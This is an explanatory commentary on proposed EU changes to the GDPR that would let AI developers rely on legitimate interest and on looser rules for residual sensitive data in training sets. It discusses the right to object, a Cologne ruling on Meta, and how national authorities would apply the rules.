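A new Article 88c would confirm that developers can rely on "legitimate interest" when they use personal data to develop or operate AI. This legal basis lets a company use data without consent unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh its own. The developer would have to limit the data it selects, guard against the model disclosing data it has retained, and inform people better. Anyone could object to the use of their data without giving a reason. The developer would still need consent where another law expressly requires it.

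The EU's data protection authorities already accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interest can cover training a model, depending on the case. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on its users' public posts. So the new article would mainly make it harder for a national authority to take a stricter view. The right to object is of limited use, because people often do not know that their data is in a training set, and the data is hard to remove from a finished model.

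The second change is more significant. Text collected from the internet nearly always includes some sensitive information, such as a forum post about a relative's illness. The GDPR has no exception that clearly covers it, so the legality of training on such text is uncertain. The proposal would allow this leftover data if developers took measures to avoid collecting it and removed whatever they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would instead have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

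These conditions are realistic, since nobody can check trillions of words by hand. They are also much looser than those in Article 4a, which requires a developer to delete the data. Much would depend on how "disproportionate" is interpreted, because the larger the training set, the more easily a developer could claim that removal was too much work. The companies that collected the most data might therefore benefit most.

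Parliament and the Council do not appear to have adopted this proposal as of early December 2026, and may still change or drop these provisions. A developer starting a training run in early 2027 should therefore plan for the current GDPR, under which national data protection authorities, not the AI Office, decide whether the developer may use the data.
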